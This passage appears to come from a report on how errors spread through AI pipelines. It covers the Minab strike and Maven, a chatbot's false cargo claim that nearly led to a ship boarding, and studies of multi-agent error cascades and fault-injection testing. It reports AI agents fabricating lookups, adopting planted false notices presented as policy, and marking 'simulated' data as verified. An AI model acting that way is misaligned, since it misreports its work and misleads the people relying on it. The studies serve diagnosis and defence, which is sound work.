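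At least one analyst noticed changes at the site as early as 2019, but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main intelligence database the military uses for targeting. As a result, the analyst's note never corrected the database entry.

The old classification then went into Maven, a Palantir software system that combines more than 150 data inputs and helps commanders choose and coordinate targets. The site was among the targets recommended for the first day. It passed the military's usual assessments, which traditionally involve intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders. The schedule left little time for them. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and Maven did in minutes much of the target-list work that had once taken staff hours. Reviewers can also check a target's legal status and military value carefully and still approve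 a school if they all accept a record that lists it as a base.

The officials also said that no specialist in civilian harm mitigation reviewed the Minab site. The Pentagon had employed such specialists to map the civilian surroundings of possible targets, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had dismantled most of their units. US Central Command, which carried out the strike, had cut its team from ten people to one. It is unclear whether a review would have raised doubts, since the specialists might have started from the same record, but they would at least have asked which civilians were nearby.

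#### The warnings

CNN's sources describe a more direct chance to stop the strike. Zachary Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* reports that important military databases carried warnings that the information on possible Iranian targets was badly outdated, but senior commanders approved strikes without acting on the warnings. Two sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), which summarises an earlier CNN report, describes repeated warnings to verify the intelligence again.

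If this account is right, the people who approved the strike could see part of the fault, because they knew that some of their information was old. They may not have known that one of the buildings was a school, since a warning about a record's age doesn't show what has changed since. Acting on the warnings would have meant rechecking sites or removing them from the first day's list, and the commanders were under pressure to strike many targets quickly. The design of the warning may matter, but operators would also need time to act on it.

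#### Was Maven at fault?

In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to have caused the mistake. They attributed it to a kind of human error common in wartime. The newspaper noted that Claude, Anthropic's language model, works with Maven to help intelligence officers identify points of interest but does not directly create targets.

Palantir also denies that its software was at fault. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in the intelligence. Two people familiar with Palantir's contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for the quality of the data that goes into Maven.

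Officials in the Los Angeles Times investigation said some Central Command staff had relied too much on Maven's AI. The staff expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent information about targets, though it is not clear why. People familiar with Palantir's contracts said that users often come to understand such tools differently from how the contracts describe them.

These accounts are compatible. People made the original record and failed to update it, and Maven may have worked as Palantir intended when it passed the record on. Some users may have taken the absence of a warning from Maven as a sign that the data were sound. That would be an omission error of the kind Skitka described, except that they would have been relying on a monitoring function that Maven apparently lacked. Whether Palantir bears any blame depends on what it told its users and what it had agreed to provide, and the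 public accounts do not establish either.

It is less clear how this story fits with CNN's. If databases warned commanders that the intelligence was old, it seems odd that other staff were waiting for Maven to warn them. The warnings may have reached senior commanders but not the staff who prepared the targets, or Maven may not have displayed warnings from the databases behind it. If the warnings never reached the staff, the military needs to improve how it passes them on. If commanders saw them and went ahead anyway, it needs to change who may override a warning, and on what grounds.

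Palantir has since added functions to Maven that re-examine the underlying intelligence, look for reasons to disqualify a target and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that these functions had already caught some anomalies. This evidence is encouraging but weak, because it doesn't include a catch rate or a false-alarm rate. It suggests that software could have performed a check that some staff believed was already in place.

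#### The unpublished report

When Hegseth announced the inquiry in March, he promised to share the truth once the Pentagon had found it, according to Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* (2026). The investigating officer submitted findings to Central Command in April. In mid-October, officials planned to withhold the report until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. No news of its release had appeared by early December.

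As of early July, the military had also not ordered a standard step in assessing the strike, in which analysts, usually from the Defense Intelligence Agency, review all the relevant satellite images and other intelligence. A US official told Cohen that the internal inquiry was meant to replace this step, but another CNN source said both could have gone ahead at the same time.

A United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike amounted to a war crime and said that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target. These findings concern legal duties and do not identify which component or person in the targeting chain could have caught the error.

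### The Chinese ship, 2026

A few weeks or months after the Minab strike, the US military prepared to board a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East because of a false intelligence report. According to the report, which had circulated across the military in spring 2026, the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) broke the story for CNN in September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

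An analyst at Special Operations Command entered information about a Chinese ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot. The chatbot combined open sources with classified communications intercepts and reached the wrong conclusion about the cargo, according to Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, which cites CNN's reporting. CNN could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system.

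The analyst did not notice the error and used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report. This step made the claim look more reliable without adding any evidence. Decision-makers would have questioned whether a chatbot's answer was made up, but they were used to trusting standard intelligence reports, which normally contain the work of trained analysts. They had no obvious way to tell that a chatbot had supplied this report's central claim.

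Commanders treated the report as accurate. Armed teams were preparing to board the ship and aircraft were already in the air when officials examined the report more closely. They discovered that AI had helped to produce it and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo, and they called off the operation. Nobody has explained publicly what prompted the closer look. It may have been a routine check before a risky operation, or somebody may have found the claim implausible. A routine check would probably catch the next such error too, but one person's suspicion might not.

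The officials had more time than the Tempe operator, because a ship moves slowly and an interception takes a while to prepare. They could go back to the material behind the report and stop the operation at any point before the boarding. They also had a strong reason to check, since boarding a Chinese vessel could have led to a confrontation with China.

Press reports give reason to doubt that the military's safeguards work well. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* reports that, according to CNN's sources, similar errors had happened before. Officials familiar with the systems said the government has no single standard for checking AI-produced information, Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* reports. A false claim about an ordinary truck or warehouse would be less likely to get a last-minute second look than one about a Chinese ship.

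### What made the errors visible

| | Tempe | San Francisco | Minab | Chinese ship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First error | Wrong and changing labels | Wrong assessment of the collision | Outdated record of a military site | False claim about cargo |
| Evidence against it | Woman visible through the windscreen | Woman under the car | Satellite pictures, a 2019 note | Intelligence behind the report |
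| Last chance to stop | Operator brakes or steers | Car stays still after first stop | Commanders heed the warnings | Officials check the report |
| Main source | Federal investigation | Investigation that Cruise commissioned | Anonymous officials | Anonymous officials |

In each case, evidence of the error existed outside the output that led to the decision, but only the officials in the ship case are known to have examined it in time. The operator in Tempe was looking elsewhere, no operator was in the Cruise taxi, and the 2019 note about the Minab site was in a separate system. A human check can therefore fail even when the mistake is easy to recognise. Any adult would have known that the woman in Tempe was a pedestrian and that the building with a painted playground was probably a school.

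The errors also left different traces inside the pipelines. In Tempe the label changed many times in four seconds, a strong sign that the system could not identify the object. Disagreement between the five segmentation networks at Moorfields was a similar sign. The prediction component in Tempe made matters worse by starting again after each change instead of treating the changes as a reason for caution. At Minab the age of the record was a warning sign, and CNN's sources say that the databases did flag it. The formatting of the ship report, by contrast, removed the clearest sign of where the claim came from. A line stating that a chatbot had identified the cargo would have given every reader a reason to check the claim.

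The cases also differ in whether the fault lay in a model or in the data people gave it. The ship is the clearest example of a model fault. CNN's sources blame the chatbot's inference, although outsiders cannot check the intelligence it received. At Minab, according to the published accounts, the record was wrong before it reached Maven, so a more accurate model would have helped only if it also checked the record against newer evidence. Better record-keeping would probably not have stopped the chatbot from inventing nuclear cargo.

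The Tempe crash involved a third kind of fault, in the system's design. The labels were wrong, but Uber's engineers had also designed the system to discard the tracking history, assume that "other" objects stand still, and delay braking. Either better labels or a prediction component that could handle wrong ones might have prevented the crash. Exponent's findings on the Cruise taxi point to errors in sensing and positioning, but the decision to pull over also depended on a rule for what to do after a collision. In both crashes, an investigator who asks only whether the AI misidentified something could miss possible repairs to the design.

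These explanations do not all deserve the same confidence. The NTSB published its evidence, including second-by-second records, so outsiders can check its reasoning. The main facts of the Cruise crash are also well established, but a firm working for the company selected and redacted the technical evidence. Satellite pictures independently confirm that the school in Minab was separate from the base. However, the claims about bypassed warnings and what staff expected of Maven come from anonymous sources whose motives and access the public cannot assess. The Pentagon's report could confirm or contradict these claims.

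The ship story has the weakest support. Several news outlets have repeated it, but they all rely on CNN's report and its four sources. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's request for comment. The story is specific, plausible, and consistent with how chatbots are known to fail. But it cannot show how common such errors are, because they become public only when someone catches the error and tells a reporter, or when the consequences are too serious to hide.

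## How do errors spread through chains of language-model agents?

A language-model agent is a language model given a role, such as researcher, programmer or reviewer, and often tools such as a web browser. Developers connect agents into pipelines where agents read each other's messages. The two networks in the Moorfields eye system communicated through a map with 15 fixed classes, whereas agents usually exchange free text, which can carry almost any information but has no fixed place for a confidence score or a source.

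Suppose the first agent in a chain writes that a supplier "probably moved to Leeds". The second drops the doubt when it summarises this as "the supplier is based in Leeds". The third puts the Leeds address in a draft contract, and the fourth cites the contract to confirm the address. The fourth agent now appears to have two sources for a claim that nobody checked. The false report about the Chinese ship gained credibility in a similar way when an analyst used AI to put a chatbot's answer into a standard format.

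A correct message can also cause an error if the next agent misreads it. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) gives an example in which a program correctly identified Braintree and Honolulu as the two birthplaces of US presidents that are farthest apart. The next agent misread the result as Honolulu and Quincy, and the wrong pair ended up in the final answer.

### How agents adopt a false claim

*From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) models how a single false claim spreads through a group of agents. An agent has *adopted* the claim if its output implies the claim or depends on it, but not if it mentions the claim only to reject it. For example, an agent that writes code for the wrong database has adopted a false claim about the database, even if it never mentions the claim. Searching the messages for the claim's wording would therefore miss some adoptions.

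The *adoption probability* s_i(t) is the probability that agent i has adopted the claim at round t. The *error coverage* S(t) is the average of this probability over all agents. If coverage stays above a chosen threshold for several rounds, the group has reached a "false consensus". The adoption probability changes from one round to the next as follows:

s_i(t+1) = (1 − δ) × s_i(t) + (1 − s_i(t)) × f_i(t)

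f_i(t) = 1 − the product of (1 − β × s_j(t)) over every agent j whose messages agent i reads

Here δ is the chance that an agent drops the claim in a given round, for example by correcting itself. β is the chance that a message from an agent that has adopted the claim makes the reader adopt it too. When Xie and colleagues fitted the model to a layout in which agents broadcast to one another, β was 0.37. At that value, a reader adopts the claim 37% of the time after one message, and with probability 1 − 0.63⁵, or 90%, after messages from five such agents. The formula treats the five messages as independent, even if they all repeat one original mistake. In the four layouts the researchers fitted, δ was at most 0.025, so agents hardly ever dropped the claim once they had adopted it.

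The model's condition for a claim to spread from a small start is β × ρ(A) > δ. A is a table of which agents read which others, and ρ(A), its largest eigenvalue in absolute value, is higher when the agents are more densely connected. The condition suits groups that talk back and forth, but not one-way chains, where ρ(A) is zero and the condition never holds even though a false claim can still pass from the first agent to the last.

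The researchers measured the spread by putting a plausible but outdated notice about a change of data source into the first agent's instructions in six widely used frameworks for building agent systems. In five of them, every agent eventually adopted the notice, even where some agents were assigned to review the others' work. In systems where a central agent coordinates the rest, errors spread much further when they started at that agent. In LangGraph, an error that started at the central agent reached 100% of agents, compared with 9.7% for one that started at an outlying agent. In CrewAI, the figures were 100% and 15.9%.

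These results probably overstate how easily an ordinary mistake spreads, because agents are supposed to follow their instructions. In almost all settings, a false claim rarely affected the final output when the researchers inserted it as a plain message instead. Presenting the claim as company policy raised the share of affected outputs to 85% or more in most tests outside CrewAI. A claim's apparent authority can therefore matter as much as the system's layout.

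#### Tracking claims between agents

Xie and colleagues also built a filter between the agents. It splits each message into single claims and compares them with a record of confirmed claims and their provenance. The filter forwards claims that follow from the record. It returns claims that contradict the record to the sender, with the conflicting evidence and a request to rewrite. It treats the rest as uncertain and handles them in one of three modes. The fast mode labels them as uncertain and forwards them. The balanced mode checks only those from influential agents, such as the one that summarises the other agents' work. The strict mode checks them all against a knowledge base.

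The researchers tested the filter by planting false claims in three frameworks. On average, the final output was free of the planted claim in 89% of runs in the fast mode and 94% in the strict mode. Asking agents to review their own messages instead kept the claim out of the final output in only 32% of runs. The strict mode used about 58,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process) for each usable, clean output, compared with 21,000 for the fast mode and 13,000 for self-review.

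Most of the benefit depended on the filter's ability to block messages. Without that ability, it kept only 3.1% of outputs clean, about the same as the 2.2% with no protection.

The filter also depends on the established record being correct. At Minab the established entry was outdated, so a filter of this kind could have rejected an analyst's newer note for contradicting it.

### Errors that later agents remove

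Passing an answer through several agents can also reduce errors. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) ran 500 chains of two or three agents on ten subjects, including DNA, black holes and the Roman Empire. Each agent received the original question and all earlier answers, then wrote its own. The researchers split the answers into individual claims and scored each from 0 to 1 for hallucination, meaning plausible statements without factual support. The scores combined a comparison against reference facts with a language model's judgement.

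In the three-agent chains, the average score fell from 0.422 for the first agent to 0.272 for the last. But factual accuracy, measured separately, also slipped from 0.789 to 0.769. Tracking claims from one agent to the next helps explain this. About 35% of the tracked claims were errors that the next agent corrected, 19% were errors it weakened, 21% were errors it left unchanged, and 7% were errors it made worse. The next agent also deleted 11% of claims and damaged or needlessly removed about 4% that had been right, so a chain can make an answer look safer partly by leaving things out.

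The fall in the hallucination score also partly reflects which model the researchers put in each position. The published averages imply that GPT-5.3 was always the first agent in the main experiment and that Llama 3 70B was always the last in the three-agent chains. In a separate test that varied the order, chains ending with GPT-5.3 had final scores of 0.33 to 0.34, still lower than the 0.42 that GPT-5.3 averaged as the first agent. A later position therefore seems to help, but by less than the main result suggests.

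These findings seem to conflict with the near-total spread that Xie and colleagues observed. One likely explanation is that the agents had different means of checking. A model that has learned a lot about photosynthesis can detect a false statement about chloroplasts, but its training doesn't cover whether a company moved its data last month, so it has to accept the notice or look for evidence elsewhere. Many upstream faults in practical pipelines, such as an old address, a misread invoice or a wrong cargo, also can't be detected from training alone.

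### Messages that pass the format check

Developers often require agents to fill in a fixed form so that ordinary software can read the output. The software then checks that every required field is present. *Evidence-State Reliability Under Controlled Degradation* (Rahman, 2026) tested what such a check reveals when the evidence behind the output gets worse.

The test used 60 cases based on complaints to a US consumer finance regulator. One stage of the pipeline made a decision, a second audited it, and a third handled escalated problems. The same model, GLM-5.2, performed all three. Each case came in four versions: one with full evidence, one with details lost in compression, one with parts of the evidence missing, and one with conflicting information added.

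| Evidence | Output in valid format | Output counted as successful |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 51% | 51% |
| Compressed | 85% | 0% |
| Parts missing | 58% | 0% |
| Conflicting | 79% | 0% |

The share of valid outputs rose at all three stages for every kind of damage, although the rise could be due to chance when the damage was missing evidence. An engineer who watched only the rate of format errors would have concluded that the pipeline was improving.

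An output counted as successful only if it was in a valid format and contained the model's own positive judgement of validity. An output that correctly reported too little evidence would therefore count as unsuccessful, so the zeros in the last column do not show that every decision was wrong. The experiment was also a single run with one model.

The audit stage reported damaged evidence in all 141 of its valid outputs for damaged cases, but none of the 112 valid outputs from the escalation stage counted as a recovery. A warning is of little use to a later agent that cannot obtain the missing evidence or stop the decision.

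### Predicting the spread from each agent's response

*From Local Errors to System Failures* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method called Response-Aware Error Propagation among Agents (REPA). It uses measurements of the individual agents to predict how strongly an error will affect a chain's final answer.

The first step is to run the system twice on the same question with the same settings, adding an error only in the second run. A separate language model compares each agent's inputs and outputs across the two runs. It scores the differences from 0 to 1 for four kinds of error: factual mistakes, hallucinations, departures from the source and irrelevant content.

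The second step is to estimate a *response matrix* for each agent by regression on many such pairs. This table shows how much each kind of change in the agent's input alters each kind of error in its output. For example, an entry of 0.3 might mean that a factual change of 1.0 in the input adds 0.3 to the output's hallucination score. A second matrix describes how changes in the source material and in upstream messages combine to change the agent's input.

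In the third step, REPA multiplies the matrices along every path through the workflow from the added error to the final answer, then adds up the products.

Suppose a chain has two agents and one kind of error, and each agent's output changes by half as much as its input. If an altered document changes the first agent's input by 0.8, that agent's output changes by 0.4. The second agent's input changes by 90% of that, or 0.36, so the final answer changes by 0.18.

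Suppose the second agent also reads the altered document, which adds 0.2 to the change in its input. Half of that reaches the answer, so the answer changes by a total of 0.18 + 0.10, or 0.28. Making the first agent perfectly resistant would remove only the 0.18. The 0.28 is the size of the change in the answer, not a 28% chance of failure. REPA differs in this way from the transmission formula, which uses probabilities.

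The researchers tested REPA on six workflows using three of Alibaba's Qwen models. They compared the predicted effects with the measured ones by rank correlation, which is 1 if the predictions put the conditions in exactly the right order and about 0 if the order is no better than chance. REPA averaged 0.84. A direct regression, which predicts the change in the answer from the original change without modelling the agents in between, averaged 0.47. REPA was only slightly better at predicting the size of the effect, with an average error of about 0.23 compared with 0.25 for the direct regression. It is therefore more useful for choosing which of several workflows need attention than for estimating the damage in any one of them.

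All these scores come from a language model. Its scores agreed well with those of two stronger models on factual errors, but less well on hallucinations. The researchers note that this comparison does not validate the earlier scores that the prediction results rely on.

The experiments also showed that errors reduced accuracy more when the agents shared the faulty material. When all the agents received it, accuracy fell by an average of 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model. When only one agent received it, accuracy fell by about 2 to 4 points. The other agents can often make up for one agent's bad input, but not if they have all read the same wrong document.

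#### Choosing where to add evidence

Yu and colleagues also used REPA to choose one agent that would receive extra documents from a search. Compared with no search, this raised accuracy by an average of 19 percentage points and used 16% more tokens. Much of the gain may come from having the documents, so the comparison with other ways of distributing them is more informative. Giving them to the agents at the start of the workflow used more tokens and was less accurate than giving them to the selected agent with all three models. Giving them to every agent used about 1.7 times as many tokens as giving them to the selected one. It was 2 points more accurate with one model, more accurate by a wider margin with another, and 4 points less accurate with the third.

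REPA therefore seems useful for saving tokens. But the researchers ran this test on questions without added errors, so the 19 points show better question answering in general, not recovery from an error cascade.

### Contrary evidence that agents did not use

Planted errors make a cascade easy to follow, but they may not resemble the mistakes that agents make on their own. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) studied 95 failed runs from two public collections, covering six multi-agent systems. Most tasks involved answering questions using web searches, files or code.

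The faults usually entered early. In the 88 runs from the larger collection, the median fault came 18% of the way through. The most common kind, in 42% of all 95 runs, was a wrong decision by an agent that had adequate information. Another 26% began with a fabrication, such as a lookup the agent never performed. In some runs, a manager agent gave its team a garbled version of the task, and the team answered the wrong question.

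In 68 of the failed runs (72%), the log contained evidence against the error before the run failed. In 60 of those 68 (88%, or about 63% of all failures), no agent acted on it. In 41 of the 60, the evidence was in an agent's input but the agent never mentioned it. In the other 19, an agent acknowledged the evidence and carried on. In one of these, a verifying agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

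An agent or tool flagged a problem in 29 runs, and some response followed in 34. Four of the responses removed part of the wrong belief, plan or other stored information, but none removed all of it. Typically an agent chose a different next action but kept the belief that caused the problem, so the problem returned in another form. Restoring a saved copy of the agent's memory from just before the fault would have been enough to fix it in only 35 runs. In 56 others, the fault was in the plan, the task description or the rule for when to stop, so the restored agent would have repeated it.

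These figures cover only failed runs, so they cannot show how often agents catch their own mistakes. If an agent had used the contrary evidence to fix the problem, the run would probably have succeeded and stayed out of the sample. This also makes it less surprising that no response in the sample fully worked. Contrary evidence is also easier to recognise for a reader who already knows that the run failed.

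Anthropic's Claude, a language model, annotated the logs. A separate instance read each log in full and filled in a 38-field form, citing particular steps or lines. Software checked that the forms were complete and used the permitted terms. The researchers compared Claude's answers with human labels for the 88 runs in the larger collection. These labels mark the step whose correction would have prevented the failure, which may not be the step where the fault began. The step where Claude judged that the fault began was within one step of the human label in 52 runs (59%). It was earlier than the label in 37 runs and later in 11, and the researchers checked those 11 by hand. They had no second set of human annotations to compare with Claude's, so the exact percentages are less certain than the general pattern.

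#### Cascades within a single agent

A single agent's errors can also carry over into its own later work. *LongDS-Bench* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested single agents on 68 long data-analysis tasks, each with about 33 requests that often depended on earlier results. It defines a *cascade error* as a wrong answer to a request that the agent handles correctly except that it uses an incorrect earlier result. For instance, an agent might correctly calculate average sales per shop, but from a table in which it had previously deleted the wrong shops.

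Failures caused by the length of the task made up between 52% and 69% of all failures, depending on the model, and cascade errors were the largest category among them. The coding agent Codex classified the failures, and its labels agreed fairly well with those of human auditors (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.75). The best of the five models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 48% of requests correctly. Newer models may do better, but their later steps would still depend on earlier results.

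Xu and colleagues also tried clearing the agent's stored variables and results partway through. This slightly helped agents that had been doing badly but substantially hurt those that had been doing well. A reset can remove an old error, but the agent also loses correct work and has to rebuild it.

### Finding the responsible agent and step

After a failure, finding where the chain went wrong can mean reading hundreds of messages, which takes engineers a long time. *Automated failure attribution* uses software to find the responsible agent and step from the log. The usual benchmark is Who&When, which Shaokun Zhang and colleagues published in 2025. It contains 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems, with human labels for the responsible agent and the decisive step, according to *FALAT* (2026), one of several recent attribution methods. The decisive step is the earliest one whose correction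 would have turned the failure into a success.

When a chain of agents fails, it is easier to identify the agent that made the decisive error than the step where it occurred. If a web-searching agent sends 20 messages and the third contains the decisive error, a method that blames the ninth still identifies the right agent. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that every method it compared was markedly less accurate at identifying the step than at identifying the agent. The step is usually more useful to an engineer repairing the pipeline, because it shows which input the agent had and what it did with it.

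Guo and colleagues' method, BLADE, focuses on hand-offs. It estimates which earlier messages each decision depended on, then checks whether the agent used each message faithfully, introduced a new error, passed on an old one or repaired it. Finally, a model reads the whole log and these findings and picks the decisive step. On 1,228 failed runs, BLADE named the right step 2.2 to 11.1 percentage points more often than a model that was just given the whole log and asked to find it. BLADE was best or tied for best among eight methods on every part of the test.

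Knowing only which messages a decision depended on gave mixed results. Adding the findings about how agents used those messages improved step accuracy by 2.4 to 3.4 points on all four parts of the test where the researchers tried it. On three of the parts, BLADE did as well as or better than checking every possible hand-off, while checking only 13% to 23% as many.

These studies use different runs and scoring rules, so no single best accuracy applies to all of them. *DeFA* (2026), for example, also reports how often a method comes within one or three steps of the right answer, while *FALAT* allows an error of up to five steps. The Who&When runs are also fairly old, since GPT-4o generated them, as *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) notes.

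Some of the labels are also questionable. Wang and colleagues found that 26 of the 58 runs from one system in Who&When had crashed when a content filter blocked a request. In 25 of these, the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had written. The human annotators still blamed an agent for the failure, and in 21 cases they chose a different agent from the one whose request was blocked. An attribution method can therefore score well on these runs by naming an agent that did not produce the final answer.

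A newer benchmark, Who&When Pro, avoids the need to judge afterwards which error caused a failure. *ReCast* (2026) explains that the benchmark's developers inserted an error into successful runs and kept only those that then failed, which left 12,326 failed runs with a known decisive error. Inserted errors may be easier or harder to find than agents' own errors, so a method for finding errors needs to do well on both kinds before engineers rely on it.

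## How can testing show which component errors matter?

A log of a failed run can show which components were wrong, but not whether correcting any one of them would have changed the result. To find out, testers have to rerun the pipeline with a change. In *fix substitution*, they replace one component's output with a correct one and check whether the final decision improves. In *fault injection*, they insert an error at one component and check whether the final decision gets worse.

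Fix substitution starts from failures that have already happened, so it suits a team deciding what to repair. Fault injection can start from cases that went well, which makes it useful for systems that rarely fail or are too dangerous to let fail.

### Correcting one output at a time

Ng (2018), in *Machine Learning Yearning*, gives a procedure for a pipeline in which component A feeds B and B feeds C. The tester works through the following steps for each mistake in a test set:

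1. Replace A's output by hand with a perfect one, and run B and C on it. If the final output is now right, attribute the mistake to A and stop.
2. Otherwise, replace B's output with a perfect one and run C. If the final output is now right, attribute the mistake to B and stop.
3. Otherwise, attribute the mistake to C.

At the military base, A is the classifier, B the situation assessment and C the planner. For the farmer's lorry, the tester changes the classifier's output from "rocket launcher" to "flatbed lorry" and reruns the later components. If the planner now recommends leaving the lorry alone, the tester counts the case as a classifier error. If the assessment still rates the lorry as hostile, perhaps because it stopped within rocket range, the tester corrects the assessment next. After a hundred such cases, the tally suggests which component the developers should work on first.

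It can still be unclear which component is at fault. Ng's example is a system that finds a cat in a photograph, crops the picture around it and then decides whether the cat is Siamese. If the crop is poor but a skilled person could still recognise a Siamese in it, both components could have done better. In Ng's procedure, the tester gives the second component a perfect crop and, if it then answers correctly, attributes the error to the first.

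This rule always attributes a failure to the earliest component whose correction would have prevented it. The lorry case would count against the classifier even if an assessment that took account of the 0.81 confidence score would also have prevented the failure. The tally therefore gives little information about the value of making later components more tolerant of bad input, which was among the most effective changes in the worked example of transmission rates.

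The order of testing also matters when two components work side by side. In another of Ng's examples, a car detector and a pedestrian detector both feed a path planner. If correcting either detector would fix the path, the tester will blame whichever one they correct first. If the path needs both corrections, a tester who keeps the first correction while trying the second will blame the second detector, and a tester who removes it will blame the planner, which may be working correctly. Ng expects the order to make only a slight difference, which is reasonable if most failures have a single cause. Otherwise, the team can test the corrections in combination.

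Ng also suggests comparing each component with a person who receives the same input. If both detectors and the planner match human performance but the car still drives worse than a person who can see the camera images, the pipeline's design is at fault. The planner may not be receiving information it needs, such as the position of the lane markings. This comparison would have been revealing in the Tempe case, because a person who knew only that an "other" object was at a certain spot could not have predicted the woman's path either.

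### Repairing a captioning system by hand

Nushi and colleagues applied fix substitution to the photo-captioning pipeline that wrongly described a blender on top of a cake. As Kästner and colleagues point out, inspection alone could not show which component caused the error, since even the language model had ranked that sentence only 108th out of 500.

The researchers randomly chose 1,000 photographs from a standard collection and paid online workers to rate the captions and correct each component's output. For the detector, workers added or removed objects and activities. For the language model, workers removed implausible or badly phrased sentences without seeing the photograph, because the language model doesn't receive it as input. For the ranker, workers chose the best of its top ten captions. The researchers fed each correction back into the pipeline, ran the remaining components and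 asked workers to rate the new captions.

| Component corrected | Satisfactory captions |
|---|---|
| None | 57.8% |
| Language model | 59.3% |
| Detector | 68.0% |
| Ranker | 73.6% |
| All three | 86.9% |

The system's designers had assumed that improving the detector would help more than improving the ranker. This was natural, because the detector comes first and looked poor when tested alone, with only 44% of the objects it listed matching the workers' corrected lists. But many of its mistakes may not have reached the caption, because the ranker has access to the photograph and can pass over sentences about things not in it. When workers chose from the ranker's top ten captions, they picked one other than its top-ranked caption for 76.9% of the photographs.

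The comparison somewhat favours the ranker. A worker who picks the best finished caption does nearly the same job as the worker who later rates it, so a perfect last component will usually look valuable. Even so, for 19.2% of the photographs, most workers found no suitable caption among the ten, so improving the ranker alone could not have helped. The figures are also based on perfect corrections, which developers may be unable to achieve. Nushi and colleagues suggest applying only some of the workers' corrections to simulate a more realistic improvement.

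Correcting only the detected activities reduced the share of satisfactory captions from 57.8% to 57.1%. The drop of seven captions in 1,000 could be chance, but the researchers also saw how such a correction can make captions worse. The language model could not always make sensible sentences from the corrected verbs and produced phrases such as "A woman holding an office". Correcting only the objects raised the share to 69.1%, slightly more than correcting both objects and activities. A team that improved only activity detection would probably have seen little benefit until someone also improved the language model.

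The exercise cost $1,850, far less than building three better components to find out which one was worth having. It was possible because people can read and correct a list of objects or a set of sentences. The method is much harder to apply when components exchange long lists of numbers that people can't interpret or, as Ng notes, when people do the task badly themselves.

### Choosing which faults to insert

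The main difficulty with fault injection is the number of possible tests. In *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles*, Jha, Banerjee and colleagues (2019) tested driving systems from Nvidia and Baidu in simulation. They defined 41 types of fault, such as full throttle, a vanished obstacle or a pedestrian relabelled as a vehicle. In one simulated drive with Baidu's Apollo, each fault could occur at 2,400 different moments, giving 98,400 possible tests. Running them all, at nine minutes each, would have taken 615 days.

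Injecting about 5,000 random errors over several weeks produced no safety hazard, so random sampling didn't show which errors matter. New sensor data usually replaced the corrupted value before it could do harm, and other sensors often compensated for it.

The researchers therefore looked for moments when the car had little room for error. They defined a safety margin, δ:

δ = d_safe − d_stop

Here d_safe is how far the car can travel without hitting anything, and d_stop is the distance it needs to stop. A fault is critical if δ is positive without the fault and zero or negative with it. In one example, another car changes lanes and reduces δ from 20 metres to 2. A fault that opens the throttle at that moment causes a crash, although the same fault a few seconds earlier might have been harmless.

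To find critical faults, Jha and colleagues first ran each drive without faults and recorded the components' outputs. They then predicted the effects of faults with a Bayesian network, a model that links variables by conditional probabilities. The links followed the flow of data through the pipeline, and the researchers had trained the network on normal runs and on runs with random faults. For each moment and type of fault, their software set one variable to its corrupted value, kept the recorded values of everything the fault could not affect, predicted the car's motion one step later, and calculated the new margin from that prediction. The researchers ran a full simulation only for faults with a predicted margin of zero or less, and checked whether the car came within a metre of an obstacle or left its lane.

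The network took less than four hours to pick out 561 faults from three drives, and the simulations took about 54 hours more. Of the 561 faults, 460 (82%) caused a hazard. These were concentrated in 68 of the 7,200 moments, typically when the system had just registered a pedestrian or the car had just begun to brake. The predictions were therefore usually right about the faults they selected, but we don't know how many dangerous faults they missed, because nobody simulated all the others.

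The results also show that the same error can matter at one hand-off and not at another. About 15% of the selected faults changed an obstacle's class after the system had combined its sensor data. None changed the class from the camera alone, probably because the other sensors could compensate for that error.

### A component alone and in the whole system

In *Silent Data Corruption in Robot Operating System*, Hsiao, Wan and colleagues compared tests of single components with tests of a complete drone in simulation. Their tool, whose code they published as MAVFI, pauses the drone's software at a random moment, flips one bit in a value that a component is processing, and lets the software continue.

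In one drone study, researchers first tested each component alone, 5,000 times. A perception component that builds a three-dimensional map of occupied space looked most vulnerable. They then flew the complete drone 100 times for each component, with one fault per flight. In these flights, faults in the mapping component had almost no effect, while faults in planning and control lengthened flights by up to 57.3% and reduced the success rate by up to 8%.

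The test of the component alone counted any difference in the map as an error. During a flight, one wrong cell hardly mattered because the cells around it still showed the obstacle, but nothing similar compensated for a wrong velocity command. The researchers also count the collision check as perception, but errors there could matter, since a false alarm could make the drone plan a new route.

Not all perception errors are harmless. A flipped bit imitates a hardware fault caused by radiation or unstable voltage, which usually lasts an instant and is unrelated to what the camera sees. A software bug can give wrong values for longer, but some of those values are extreme enough for a simple range check to catch. A misclassification comes from the scene, so it can last as long as the object stays in view, and a range check won't catch it because a label such as "vehicle" is a valid value. In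 Tempe, wrong labels of one kind or another persisted for more than five seconds.

### Inserting plausible misperceptions

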